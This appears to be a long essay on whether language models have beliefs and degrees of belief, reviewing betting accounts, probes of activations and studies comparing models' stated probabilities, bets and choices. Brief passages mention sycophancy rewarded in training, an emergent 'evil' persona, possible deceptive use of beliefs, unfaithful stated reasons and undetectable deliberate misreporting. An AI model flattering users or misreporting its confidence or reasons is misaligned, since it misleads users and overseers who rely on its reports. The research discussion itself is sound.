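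Closure holds within a single piece of reasoning. If an agent has ruled out every possibility in which A is false and every possibility in which B is false, "A and B" is true in all the possibilities that remain. But belief is a disposition to use a claim as a premise, and she may be disposed to use each of several claims on different occasions without being disposed to use them all at once. Christensen's historian can rely on any one statement in his book when he answers a question about the period, but he has good reason not to rely on all of them together. To get closure for everything he believes, we would have to add the condition that he is willing to use all his beliefs as premises at once.

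Ross and Schroeder's version of the account also loosens the connection with bets. They treat belief as a *default* disposition to reason as if a claim were true, which gives way when a mistake would obviously have serious consequences. On their view, Stella still believes that steel is stronger than Styrofoam when she turns down the penny, so her refusal doesn't count against the belief. This fits how we would ordinarily describe her, but it means we can't infer from a refused bet that the agent lacks the belief unless we know why the agent refused.

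Bets can still provide evidence about premises. If Sully takes it for granted that the Red Sox won in 2004, he should see no point in paying a cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if they didn't. If he buys one, he no longer takes the win for granted, though the offer itself may have made him wonder. The premise account also doesn't specify when he should start to wonder. He needs to know how likely he is to be wrong and how bad a mistake would be to decide that, so he still needs credences, and bets remain one way to measure them.

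## Can a betting account apply to a learned system at all?

Betting accounts assume an agent who would rather win a bet than lose it. A language model can agree to pay 90 cents for a ticket that could pay a dollar, but it usually has no money to pay with and no way to collect the dollar. Even if it had a bank account, it's unclear that it would care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, conclude that the usual ways of drawing out people's beliefs, such as offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts, don't work on models.

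A model looks like Eriksson and Hájek's monk, who has opinions but doesn't want anything. But while no offer would lead the monk to bet, a model will usually say yes or no to any bet we describe. It is hard to know what those answers show.

### Substitutes for money

The easiest substitute for money is a payoff stated in the prompt. When Smolin and Wilder tell a model that missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, the model loses nothing by missing one. But if it follows the instruction, it will choose as someone with those preferences would. The model is then a little like the imaginary double in the Dutch book argument, who shares the agent's beliefs but wants only money. The prompt supplies the desires, and we hope to infer the model's beliefs from its choices.

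That works only if the model chooses by the stated payoffs. Suppose it answers that an event is 60 percent likely, then refuses a bet on it at two to one, which it should accept at any credence above a third. It may have no settled credence, or it may have one and be bad at using odds. It may also be writing what a cautious person would write when offered a bet. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) raises this last worry about choices in general, asking whether models choose in some systematic way or only imitate the reasons people give.

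Training provides stakes of a kind, but they don't depend directly on whether the model's claims are true. In the first phase, developers give the model the beginning of a passage and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine how it processes text) so that it gives a higher probability to the word that came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. Like de Finetti's squared penalty, it is lowest on average for a forecaster who states her actual probabilities. But the model's forecasts are about words, so if seven in ten texts about a bridge give the same wrong year for its opening, the best forecast of the next word puts 0.7 on that year. In the second phase, people rate the model's answers and developers make highly rated answers more likely, which partly rewards telling people what they want to hear.

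A developer could instead reward accuracy about claims, for example with the Brier score, which gives a forecaster 1 minus de Finetti's penalty. Even so, a training reward is a number that the developers' software uses to change the model's parameters, not a prize the model receives. Once the parameters are fixed, no answer earns a reward. Similarly, evolution favored traits that helped people leave more descendants, but few people place bets in order to have more descendants. A training reward can explain how a model came to bet as it does, but we can't infer from it what the model wants, if it wants anything.

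The remaining substitute is a task in which the model's choice affects what happens next. Smolin and Wilder use transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolf is and vote that player out. They ask a model only hypothetically how it would vote if this were the last round, but during a game, a model that votes out an innocent player hurts its own side. An assistant that looks up a phone number and dials it also stakes the call on every digit being right, as the subway rider stakes half an hour on the train being express. These tasks don't require anyone to mention betting, and the model's choice can depend on a whole conjunction.

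Of the three, I expect consequences inside a task to be the best evidence of what a model relies on. They are also the hardest to turn into numbers, because we have to know what the model is trying to achieve, and one vote shows at most that its credence was above or below some level, which we may have to guess. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour could reveal much, because models only produced text and did no long-term planning. That objection is weaker now that models play whole games against one another.

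### Belief as whatever best predicts action

Interpretationism offers a way around the problem of stakes. Smolin and Wilder quote a 2025 definition by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, which says that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. On this view, we don't have to establish that the assistant wants a dollar before we offer it a ticket. We suppose that it has a credence of 0.95 in its answer and wants to do what the prompt asks, then check whether this predicts what it does with bets, warnings, votes and other observable behavior.

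A betting account is a narrow version of the same idea, in which the only actions are purchases and the only desire is for winnings. On the wider version, as on Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, one odd refusal need not rule out a belief if the rest of the behaviour fits it.

A betting account may make it too easy to find beliefs. If a model always buys the losing ticket, we could say that it wants to win but is wrong about which ticket will win, or that it knows which ticket will lose and wants to lose. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, points out that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour, so we need some standard for what a rational agent would believe and do. He also thinks that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs.

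Smolin and Wilder face a mathematical version of this problem. They try to predict all of a model's responses about a case from one number, its supposed degree of belief. But a single number with enough decimal places could encode any list of responses. So they require a simple relation, in which a higher number means the model is more likely to act as if the claim were true. If the predictions still succeed under that restriction, calling the number a belief is informative.

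Other philosophers also want to know what happens inside the system. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give the example of a model that refers to something personal the user mentioned earlier in the conversation. An interpretationist might say that the model formed a belief and used it. A representationalist, who thinks that beliefs are internal representations, might agree, but would also look for an internal state that carries this information and helps to produce the later reply. The two views can disagree about a system that chooses its bets by looking up every offer in an enormous table. It might bet exactly as a rational believer would, although nothing inside it marks any claim as true.

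In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation.

### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside a model because we can inspect its internal states completely, which we can't do with people. As a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a separate, usually much simpler, program that uses some of these numbers, but not the sentence itself, to predict whether the model treats the sentence as true. This is like using only a brain scan to work out whether someone believes what she is reading. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief. A representation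 can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly right about things we expect the model to know. If a model has beliefs, its true ones should help explain its success. Testing this requires settled facts, for which truth usually coincides with other properties, such as being easy to check online. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell built probes that seemed very accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Probes have since improved. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that reads a single layer of Llama-3-8B and separates clear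 truths from clear falsehoods with 94 percent accuracy.

**Coherence** requires the representation to respect logic or the laws of probability, and to give the same result when we rephrase a sentence. The representation must also be "rich", so that a method that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" also works for their conjunction. We can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, this standard doesn't single out truth, because other properties, such as being true in some imaginary world, can also be coherent.

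Herrmann and Levinstein ask that outright beliefs be logically consistent, "or near enough". The qualification matters because the careful author in the preface paradox has inconsistent beliefs but coherent credences. A model with thousands of beliefs might be in the same position, so it's fairer to test its credences.

**Uniformity** requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. The evidence was mixed. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the way a model represented truth could differ between positive and negative statements, even when both were about cities, and that probes for logically complex sentences worked better at later stages of processing. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a model may evaluate A, then B, and only then "A and B". If so, a probe applied at one place in the model might detect belief in each claim but miss belief in the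 conjunction.

**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation when choosing its output. Researchers can test this by altering the activations that seem to mark a sentence as true and checking whether the model's answers get worse. This standard is the closest to a betting account because it connects the internal state to what the model does. It is hard to apply widely because a model trying to deceive us would also do better with true beliefs, but would use them quite differently.

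In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four standards. They used linear probes to look for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. They probed both the main stream of activations and individual attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

| Standard | Test | Result |
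|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether probes can tell true statements from false ones | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes that have to work across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes that learn from varied data | Consistent direction for truth across subjects |
| Use | Shifting activations along the probe's direction | Reliably changes the model's behaviour |

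The results for individual attention heads were especially encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard think their findings support the view that models can have beliefs, at least on some standard philosophical theories.

I think the result for use matters most, because it rules out the possibility that the probes merely found a pattern the model doesn't use. It doesn't quite establish that the pattern is a belief, since a direction that marked what a helpful assistant would *assert* could pass the same test. Questions about joint belief depend on how credences in several claims fit together, so we would want at least moderate coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence by its own formal standard, and notes that nobody explicitly trains these models to keep one coherent set of probabilities. It recommends using the formal theory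 to measure how far a model departs from it. That seems right, since people would fail an exact test too.

### Is it only predicting words?

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in language models. In a 2022 paper that Herrmann and Levinstein quote, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan says that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". On this view, a model that completes "New Orleans is in" with "Louisiana" has produced the word that tends to follow, and it is wrong to describe this as believing something about New Orleans. Emily Bender and her colleagues have made similar criticisms. A sceptic can add that beliefs ordinarily belong to creatures who move around in the world and find out when they are wrong.

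Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching the goal. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, yet it produced animals that keep track of where food is, because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Predicting text might likewise be easier for a system that keeps track of what is true. Whether any model does so is then an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that none may.

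The reply defeats the argument from word prediction, but it shows only that models *could* have beliefs. Evidence that they do has to come from the probes and the experiments that alter activations. There is also reason to expect a model's representations to be messier than a single record of the truth. Much of what people write is false, and a system that predicts it well has to keep track of what the writer thinks. When a model continues an essay by someone who believes the moon landings were faked, it helps to represent what that writer would treat as true.

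*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) raises a different objection. It argues that words have literal meaning only if the right kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have such intentions. If this is right, a model that writes "I'll buy the ticket" hasn't accepted a bet. That would be a serious problem for payoffs stated in a prompt, but less of one for consequences inside a task, because a vote in Werewolf removes a player whether or not the model meant anything by it.

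### Who is the believer?

Even if a language model contains beliefs, it isn't obvious whose they are. Beckmann and Butlin review the candidates, many of which come from a 2025 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers.

Chalmers rejects the obvious candidate for what holds the beliefs, the trained model, because it is an abstract mathematical function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. Goldstein and Lederman agree that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts all that behaviour. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one conversation may move from New York to Texas to California, and a single chip handles many conversations at once.

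This leaves the instance, which philosophers call a "virtual instance" to distinguish it from the hardware. Some services switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances, each continuing the conversation from the one before.

Jonathan Birch, also writing in 2025, thinks nothing persists even through one conversation. A model runs afresh for each new word, and he thinks only the transcript and the unchanging parameters connect one run with the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that attention heads also carry forward results of earlier processing. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st word or word fragment, it draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. This is a much richer connection than a transcript, though Birch could reply that the same model can recompute all of it from the transcript.

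Beckmann and Butlin add personas, the characters a model adopts to suit the context. Researchers have found directions in the activations that correspond to character traits, and training a model narrowly on insecure computer code can make it adopt a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. So the believer might be a persona within one instance, or the model whenever it adopts a given persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas. This doesn't establish that they also encode truth differently, but if they do, a probe that works on the usual assistant may give wrong results for another character.

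The choice of believer affects how we should interpret conflicting bets. Suppose one instance of a model prices a ticket on A at 90 cents and another prices it at 50. An opponent can buy the ticket from the second and sell it to the first for a sure gain of 40 cents. If the trained model is the believer, it has accepted a Dutch book, but if each instance is a separate believer, they merely disagree. Wilder raises the same question about personas, asking whether a model is a platform that can simulate several agents or one agent with beliefs underneath its characters. A conflict between characters would reveal incoherence in a single mind only in the second case.

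It also affects whether anyone believes several claims jointly. Suppose one instance has read a report on when the bridge opened and bets on A, while another has read a survey of the river and bets on B. Each may still believe both claims, because a betting account counts the bets an agent *would* take, and the first instance might also bet on B if we asked. But suppose an instance has a credence of 0.9 in a claim if it has read the relevant document and 0.4 if it hasn't, and that the claims are independent. With a threshold of 0.8, each instance believes only one claim and has a credence of 0.36 in "A and B", so neither believes the conjunction. An instance that had read both documents would have a credence of 0.81 and would believe it. Neither of the original instances violates closure, because closure applies only to a believer who holds both beliefs.

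We could still treat the two instances as parts of one larger system. *scattered thoughts on what it means for an llm to believe* asks whether such a system believes everything that any of its parts believes, or only what all of them believe. Under the first answer, the system believes both A and B, but it would also believe a contradiction if the instances disagreed. Under the second, it believes neither. A more practical test, based on a betting account, is to offer the ticket on "A and B" to the system as a whole and let it decide in its usual way. If the instances share their documents before answering, the system may buy the ticket at 80 cents. If they only report yes or no on their own claims, whoever combines the reports can't tell whether the ticket is worth buying.

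Moving everything into one conversation does not always help either. A user might ask the assistant for the length of the river and then ask it to play a Victorian surveyor who is sure of a different figure. If the surveyor bets on his figure, an account that treats the instance as the believer must count that bet alongside the assistant's own answer, while one that treats the persona as the believer can assign it to the surveyor.

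## Do a model's bets, choices and stated probabilities reveal one degree of belief?

In the strongest models researchers have tested, a single number predicts fairly well a model's answers, choices and bets about one claim. In weaker models, these outputs are often inconsistent with one another. In some experiments, models have also bet against the probabilities they state, though these experiments use different definitions of a mismatch.

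### Sixteen questions about one patient

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder published the most thorough test, which covered three fields. Models judged whether a patient had kidney disease and, from one player's view of a Werewolf game, whether another player was a werewolf. In the third field, social science, they read the materials for a survey experiment and judged whether the average answer would be higher in Condition A or Condition B. In one experiment, one group read that stocks were rising and the other read about Verizon's phone network, and both then said how blue-collar workers were doing.

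Each case had 16 prompts. Three were questions about how likely the claim was, to be answered with a number, a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. The other thirteen required a yes-or-no decision. One of these was a direct question about what to do, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve presented four decisions, each in three ways.

| Credence needed to act | As a threshold | As error costs | As a bet |
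|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Act if the probability is at least 33.3% | A missed case is 2 times as bad as a false alarm | Win 2 points or lose 1 |
| 20% | Act if it is at least 20% | 4 times as bad | Win 4 or lose 1 |
| 10% | Act if it is at least 10% | 9 times as bad | Win 9 or lose 1 |
| 5% | Act if it is at least 5% | 19 times as bad | Win 19 or lose 1 |

The three versions in each row match because a bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 breaks even at a credence of 1/(*r* + 1), the figure in the first column.

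### From answers to a hidden number

Smolin and Wilder write *z* for a model's hidden degree of belief about a case. The probabilities that the model states are scattered around *z*. For each yes-or-no decision, the chance that the model says yes follows the formula

logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β* × logit(*z*).

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. It is zero at 0.5, positive above that and negative below. Each decision has its own *α* and *β*. *β* has to be positive, so the chance of a yes rises with *z*. If *β* is large, the model switches sharply from no to yes as *z* rises. The decision's fitted threshold is the value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely, which is where logit(*z*) equals −*α*/*β*.

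For example, suppose that *β* is 3 for the bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, and that the fitted threshold is exactly 1/3. Then *α* is 3 times the logarithm of 2, or about 2.08. If *z* is 0.5, its logit is zero, so the odds that the model accepts are 8 to 1, a chance of 8/9. If *z* is 0.2, its logit is about −1.39, so the log odds of accepting are three times that plus 2.08, or about −2.08, and the chance is 1/9.

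We can also use the formula in reverse. Suppose we think a patient's *z* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5, and then the model accepts the bet. Since it would do this eight times as often at 0.5, we now give 0.5 a probability of 8/9. Next we want to predict whether the model will screen the patient if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. If *β* is again 3 and the fitted threshold is 0.2, the model says yes with a chance of 64/65 at *z* = 0.5 and 1/2 at *z* = 0.2. Our prediction is the weighted average,

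8/9 × 64/65 + 1/9 × 1/2 ≈ 0.93.

The real calculation allows every value of *z* between 0 and 1 and usually uses several outputs. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on most of the cases and then predicted the fifth they had set aside.

The method fails if the model's choices are too erratic. If *β* were 0.5 instead of 3, the model would accept the first bet 59 percent of the time at *z* = 0.5 and 41 percent of the time at *z* = 0.2. We would learn little about *z* from the model's choice, and knowing *z* would hardly help us predict whether the model would accept.

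### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They inferred *z* from the three probability questions and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. One of their measures, concordance, is how often the predictions correctly ordered two cases in which the model's real outputs differed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their outputs. Weaker models scored much lower.

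Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one barely improved the predictions. If a model's bets had reflected one degree of belief and its stated probabilities another, the second number should have helped more.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the predictions carried over to new kinds of prompt. They fitted the formula on two of the three framings and tested it on the third, and did the same with the three fields. For the best models, concordance stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation, so the formula's accuracy didn't depend only on the quirks of the prompts it was fitted on. Accuracy dropped considerably for weaker models.

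A strong model's bets add little to what its stated probability already reveals about its belief. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on all of a model's other outputs with predictions based only on the probability it stated. For the best models, the stated probability alone kept over 90 percent of the predictive performance above chance. If all the other outputs gave a concordance of 0.95, for instance, the stated probability alone would give about 0.91. A weak model's stated probability is a considerably worse guide to its belief, and that belief is itself only loosely connected with the model's decisions.

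A model's stated probability can be informative even if its bets imply a different number. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Such a model, told to screen patients at one third, might do so from about *z* = 0.35 but accept the two-to-one bet only from *z* = 0.5. On a strict betting account, its credence for a patient at *z* = 0.5 would then be 1/3, where the bet breaks even. Smolin and Wilder can instead say that the model has one degree of belief and converts it badly into bets. They add that a dislike of risk could also explain its caution. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined in detail.

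### Different reasoning, different beliefs

Smolin and Wilder measured how much an instance's earlier reasoning changes its beliefs. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases per field, five separate times per case, without asking for a number. They then had the model continue from each piece of reasoning five times and state a probability. Typically, about half of the variation among the 25 answers to a case came from differences between the five pieces of reasoning.

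They also used some of an instance's outputs to predict others. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both sets of outputs followed the same reasoning. But outputs that followed different reasoning about the same case still had some predictive value, so instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs.

If one instance of a model states a probability and another places the bet, they may have reasoned their way to different opinions, so a mismatch doesn't show that either instance bet against its own belief. A single instance asked for both can read the number it has just stated and bet to match, so the two may agree for that reason alone.

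### What a stated probability leaves out

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a February 2026 paper that Wilder also co-wrote, collects probabilities and decisions from models in separate contexts. It tests whether the stated probability could be the belief behind the decisions of a nearly rational agent, whatever that agent wants, so there is no need to guess whether a model cares about points or money.

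The researchers asked DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning) to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. They used 200 cases for each task and repeated the questions five times. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide.

If a model's stated probability reflects all its information about whether a patient is ill, then also knowing its diagnosis shouldn't help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 percent chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 40 of them with it. If those 40 turn out to have the disease more often than the other 60, the diagnoses depend on information that the stated probability leaves out.

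All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though many failed narrowly. The researchers predicted who was ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. On average, adding the decision reduced the error by 15 percent for Llama and by 5 or 6 percent for the other three models. In a blog post about this work, Wilder concludes that strong models come "pretty close" to meeting such conditions.

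Decisions should also move towards a diagnosis as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with no change between some levels of probability, and Llama's decisions about fever sometimes moved the wrong way.

A model with only one belief could still fail the first test, because its stated probability may be a noisy reading of that belief. Its decision is then a second reading, and two readings give more information than one. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. Once they allowed for the *z* inferred from all 16 outputs, a capable model's decisions carried little further information about the truth. This version of the test is easier to pass, though, because the decision was itself one of the 16 outputs they used to infer *z*.

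A model could also pass both tests while stating the wrong numbers. If it always halved its real degree of belief before reporting it, its reports would still contain all the information in its real degrees of belief, and it would still be more willing to act on a claim when it reported a higher number. The researchers accept that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting.

### Betting against the stated probability

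Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report less favorable results in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, which was titled *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* in November and December 2025. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027.

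They first measured each model's probability in two ways, by asking for a number and by comparing the probabilities it gave to the words for "true" and "false" as its next word. They then described a market, gave its price and told the model to bet part of an imaginary 100 dollars. In one version the goal was to maximise expected winnings. In another it was to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes large bets less attractive. In the second version, a model that gives yes a probability of 0.554 when the market price is 0.454 should bet the fraction (0.554 − 0.454)/(1 − 0.454) of its money on yes, or about 18 dollars.

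Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79 percent of the time. The GPT models bet against their own probabilities more than half the time. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm of wealth, most models' bets were further from the best bets, given their own probabilities, than not betting at all would have been.

Of the two prompts, only the betting prompt shows the model the market price. A sensible forecaster who gave yes a probability of 0.40 might move to 0.44 after seeing a market price of 0.454. This alone shouldn't change which side she bets on, since 0.44 is still below the price, but it leaves her so close to the price that a small difference in her reasoning next time could. The betting prompt also requires the model to bet even if it agrees with the market.

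Random variation of this kind would push the rate of matching bets down towards half, but not below it, so it can't fully explain the GPT models' results. The models also mostly chose the same side under both goals, which suggests a systematic cause. They may have bet on the outcome they expected instead of the underpriced side. If the market gives yes 0.90 and a model gives it 0.80, the model should buy no, because it can get a 20 percent chance of a dollar for 10 cents. A model that backs the likelier outcome would buy yes. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, though, so if this was their mistake, they didn't make it in every setting.

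Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong. A model whose actions fit its confidence should stick more often to answers it is more confident in. They scored this from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the rate of sticking always rose with confidence. Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B's score depended on how they measured confidence. On a set of short factual questions, it scored −0.89 when they used next-word probabilities, meaning that it tended to stick less often as confidence rose. It scored 0.64 when they used how often it repeated an answer across 100 attempts.

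This is a good reason not to treat any one measure as the model's belief. Pal and colleagues think the mismatches probably come partly from poor measurement of confidence and partly from fragile behaviour in the models. They also found that the probabilities models stated were much closer to the models' accuracy than the next-word probabilities were, but fitted the models' actions less well.

Models also seem to abstain less often than their stated confidence warrants. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when its credence is above 0.9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was informative, but that they mostly kept answering when penalties were high and lost more points than if they had acted on that confidence.

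### When the stated reason is wrong

A model's report about its own choice can also be wrong when no probabilities are involved. In June 2026 Freedman and Toni had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The models also named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute.

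For example, suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels worse on safety, and the drugs are otherwise equal. A gains 1.5 from efficacy and loses 2 from safety, for a total of −0.5. If this total is read as a logit, the model has about a 38 percent chance of choosing A. The method predicts that the model will choose B, and that safety is the main reason.

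Across eight model settings, these weights predicted 80.4 percent of new choices. But the attribute a model named matched the one the weights picked out only 61 percent of the time. Some, but not all, of the mismatches were close calls between two attributes. The researchers then retested 314 mismatches with one attribute removed from the prompt. Removing the attribute the weights had picked out changed the choice in 59 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for the attribute the model had named.

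Freedman and Toni call the pattern behind the choices "superficial belief". On a betting account, the pattern reflects the model's values more than its beliefs. The prompt states how safe each drug is, so the model doesn't need a credence in any uncertain claim to choose between them. Their result is a reason to distrust models' explanations of their choices, but it isn't evidence that models' stated probabilities are wrong.

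### Why the results differ

| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | One inferred number with 16 outputs | Strong models are predictable, weak ones much less so |
| *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* | Stated probabilities with diagnoses | The number always leaves something out, but usually not much in the strongest models |
| Pal and colleagues | Measured confidence with bets and with reactions to challenges | Frequent mismatches, even in some strong models |
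| Freedman and Toni | Stated reasons with reasons inferred from choices | Choices are predictable, reasons only partly match |

Some of the disagreement comes from different criteria. A model might accept two-to-one bets only when it states a probability of at least 60 percent. Its stated probabilities would predict its bets perfectly, so it would do very well on Smolin and Wilder's main measure, and only its fitted threshold would show that the cutoff was odd. It would also pass both tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which allow a model any consistent preferences. But whenever it stated a probability between 33 and 60 percent, it would turn down a bet that was favourable at that probability. It would therefore often fail by the standard of Pal and colleagues, who compare each bet with the best one given the model's own probability.

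Which of these standards to use depends on what we want to know. An odd threshold doesn't prevent us from predicting what a model will do, as long as the threshold is consistent and we have measured it. But to read a credence directly off a betting price, we also need the threshold to be correct.

The models differ as well. Pal and colleagues' models are older than GPT-5.6 Terra, and Smolin and Wilder found that consistency generally improved with capability. But capability doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4o did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro when Pal and colleagues challenged the models' answers. The tasks differ too, because a patient's profile gives the model the same evidence every time, while a question about the future leaves it to decide what is relevant. No study ran the same models through all of these tests, so we can't say how much each difference matters. It would help to give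 a model such as GPT-5.6 Terra the Metaculus bets, and to show it the market price before it states a probability as well as before it bets.

### One question at a time

Even Smolin and Wilder's best results concern one yes-or-no question at a time. All 16 prompts for a case are about the same patient's kidneys, the same player's role or the same pair of conditions. They infer a separate *z* for each case and don't test whether a model's beliefs about different claims are consistent with each other.

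A model's bets, choices and stated probabilities could agree on each claim even if its credences across claims are inconsistent, as one of their Werewolf games illustrates. Two of the eight players are werewolves. Neither Alex nor the first player to die is one, so both werewolves are among the other six. A model with Alex's information should therefore have credences in "this player is a werewolf" that add up to 2 across those six players. Suppose its credence is instead 0.6 for each. It might state 0.6 every time and vote and bet accordingly, so that a single number would predict its behaviour perfectly for each player. But the six credences would add up to 3.6. For each player, an opponent could sell the model a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if that player is a werewolf, collecting $3.60 in total and paying back exactly $2.

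The bets in Pal and colleagues' study and the main tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* have the same limit. Freedman and Toni's experiment doesn't measure credences. Two of the papers separately check whether related probabilities fit together. In the earlier version of their paper, Pal and colleagues tested whether models revised a probability correctly when given more of a patient's measurements, and found large errors. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* compared the overall probability of an illness with the average of its probabilities under different possible findings, weighted by how likely the model thought each finding was. The two should be equal but typically weren't, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) finds the same kind of fault in sets of related forecasts.

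## Do a model's degrees of belief fit together across several claims?

When researchers ask a language model about related claims in separate conversations, the probabilities it gives often break the laws of probability. The size of the violations depends on the model and on the wording of the questions. Strong models do much better when they answer all the questions in one conversation, but they can then see their earlier answers and adjust later ones to match.

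### Testing one law at a time

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half were about politics and society. For each pair of events, A and B, a model gave separate probabilities for A, B, "A and B", "A or B", and each event without the other.

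The researchers combined these answers into sums that equal zero for any coherent agent. Two of them are

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

and

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

The models' errors resembled errors psychologists have found in people. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms were close to zero, while sums with more added terms were too high. Larger models did better, but none was perfectly coherent.

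One explanation is that the models pull every probability towards 0.5. Suppose a model has an underlying credence *θ* but reports 0.8*θ* + 0.1. If its underlying credences are 0.3 in A, 0.2 in "B and not A" and 0.5 in "A or B", it reports 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. An opponent can sell it the first two tickets for 60 cents and buy the third for 50, a sure gain of 10 cents. But the added 0.1s cancel in the sum with two added and two subtracted terms, so a model can pass that test and still be incoherent.

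This kind of error also never puts the credence in a conjunction outside the upper and lower limits set by the credences in A and B. To find it, we have to split A into "A and B" and "A and not B" and check whether the credences in the two parts add up to the credence in A. In this example, the sum is always 0.1 too high.

In 2025, Paleka and colleagues tested forecasts against a selected list of such laws in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. According to *Dutch Books for Language Models*, they found that more coherent models tend to be more accurate, and showed that incoherent forecasts can be changed to score better however the claims turn out. For example, the agent who priced A at 0.90, B at 0.90 and "A and B" at 0.60 could lower the two single prices to 0.83 and raise the joint price to 0.67. Her prices would then be coherent, and her total squared penalty would be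 lower however A and B turned out.

| What is true | Penalty at 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 | Penalty at 0.83, 0.83, 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Only one of them | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Neither | 1.98 | 1.83 |

### Searching for the best Dutch book

Testing a model against a list of laws can miss mistakes that the list doesn't cover, so in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar have a computer search for the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. These ranges give 14 claims about where the return will fall, such as "the lowest or the highest", excluding claims that are certainly true or certainly false. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, for 100 combinations of stock and date.

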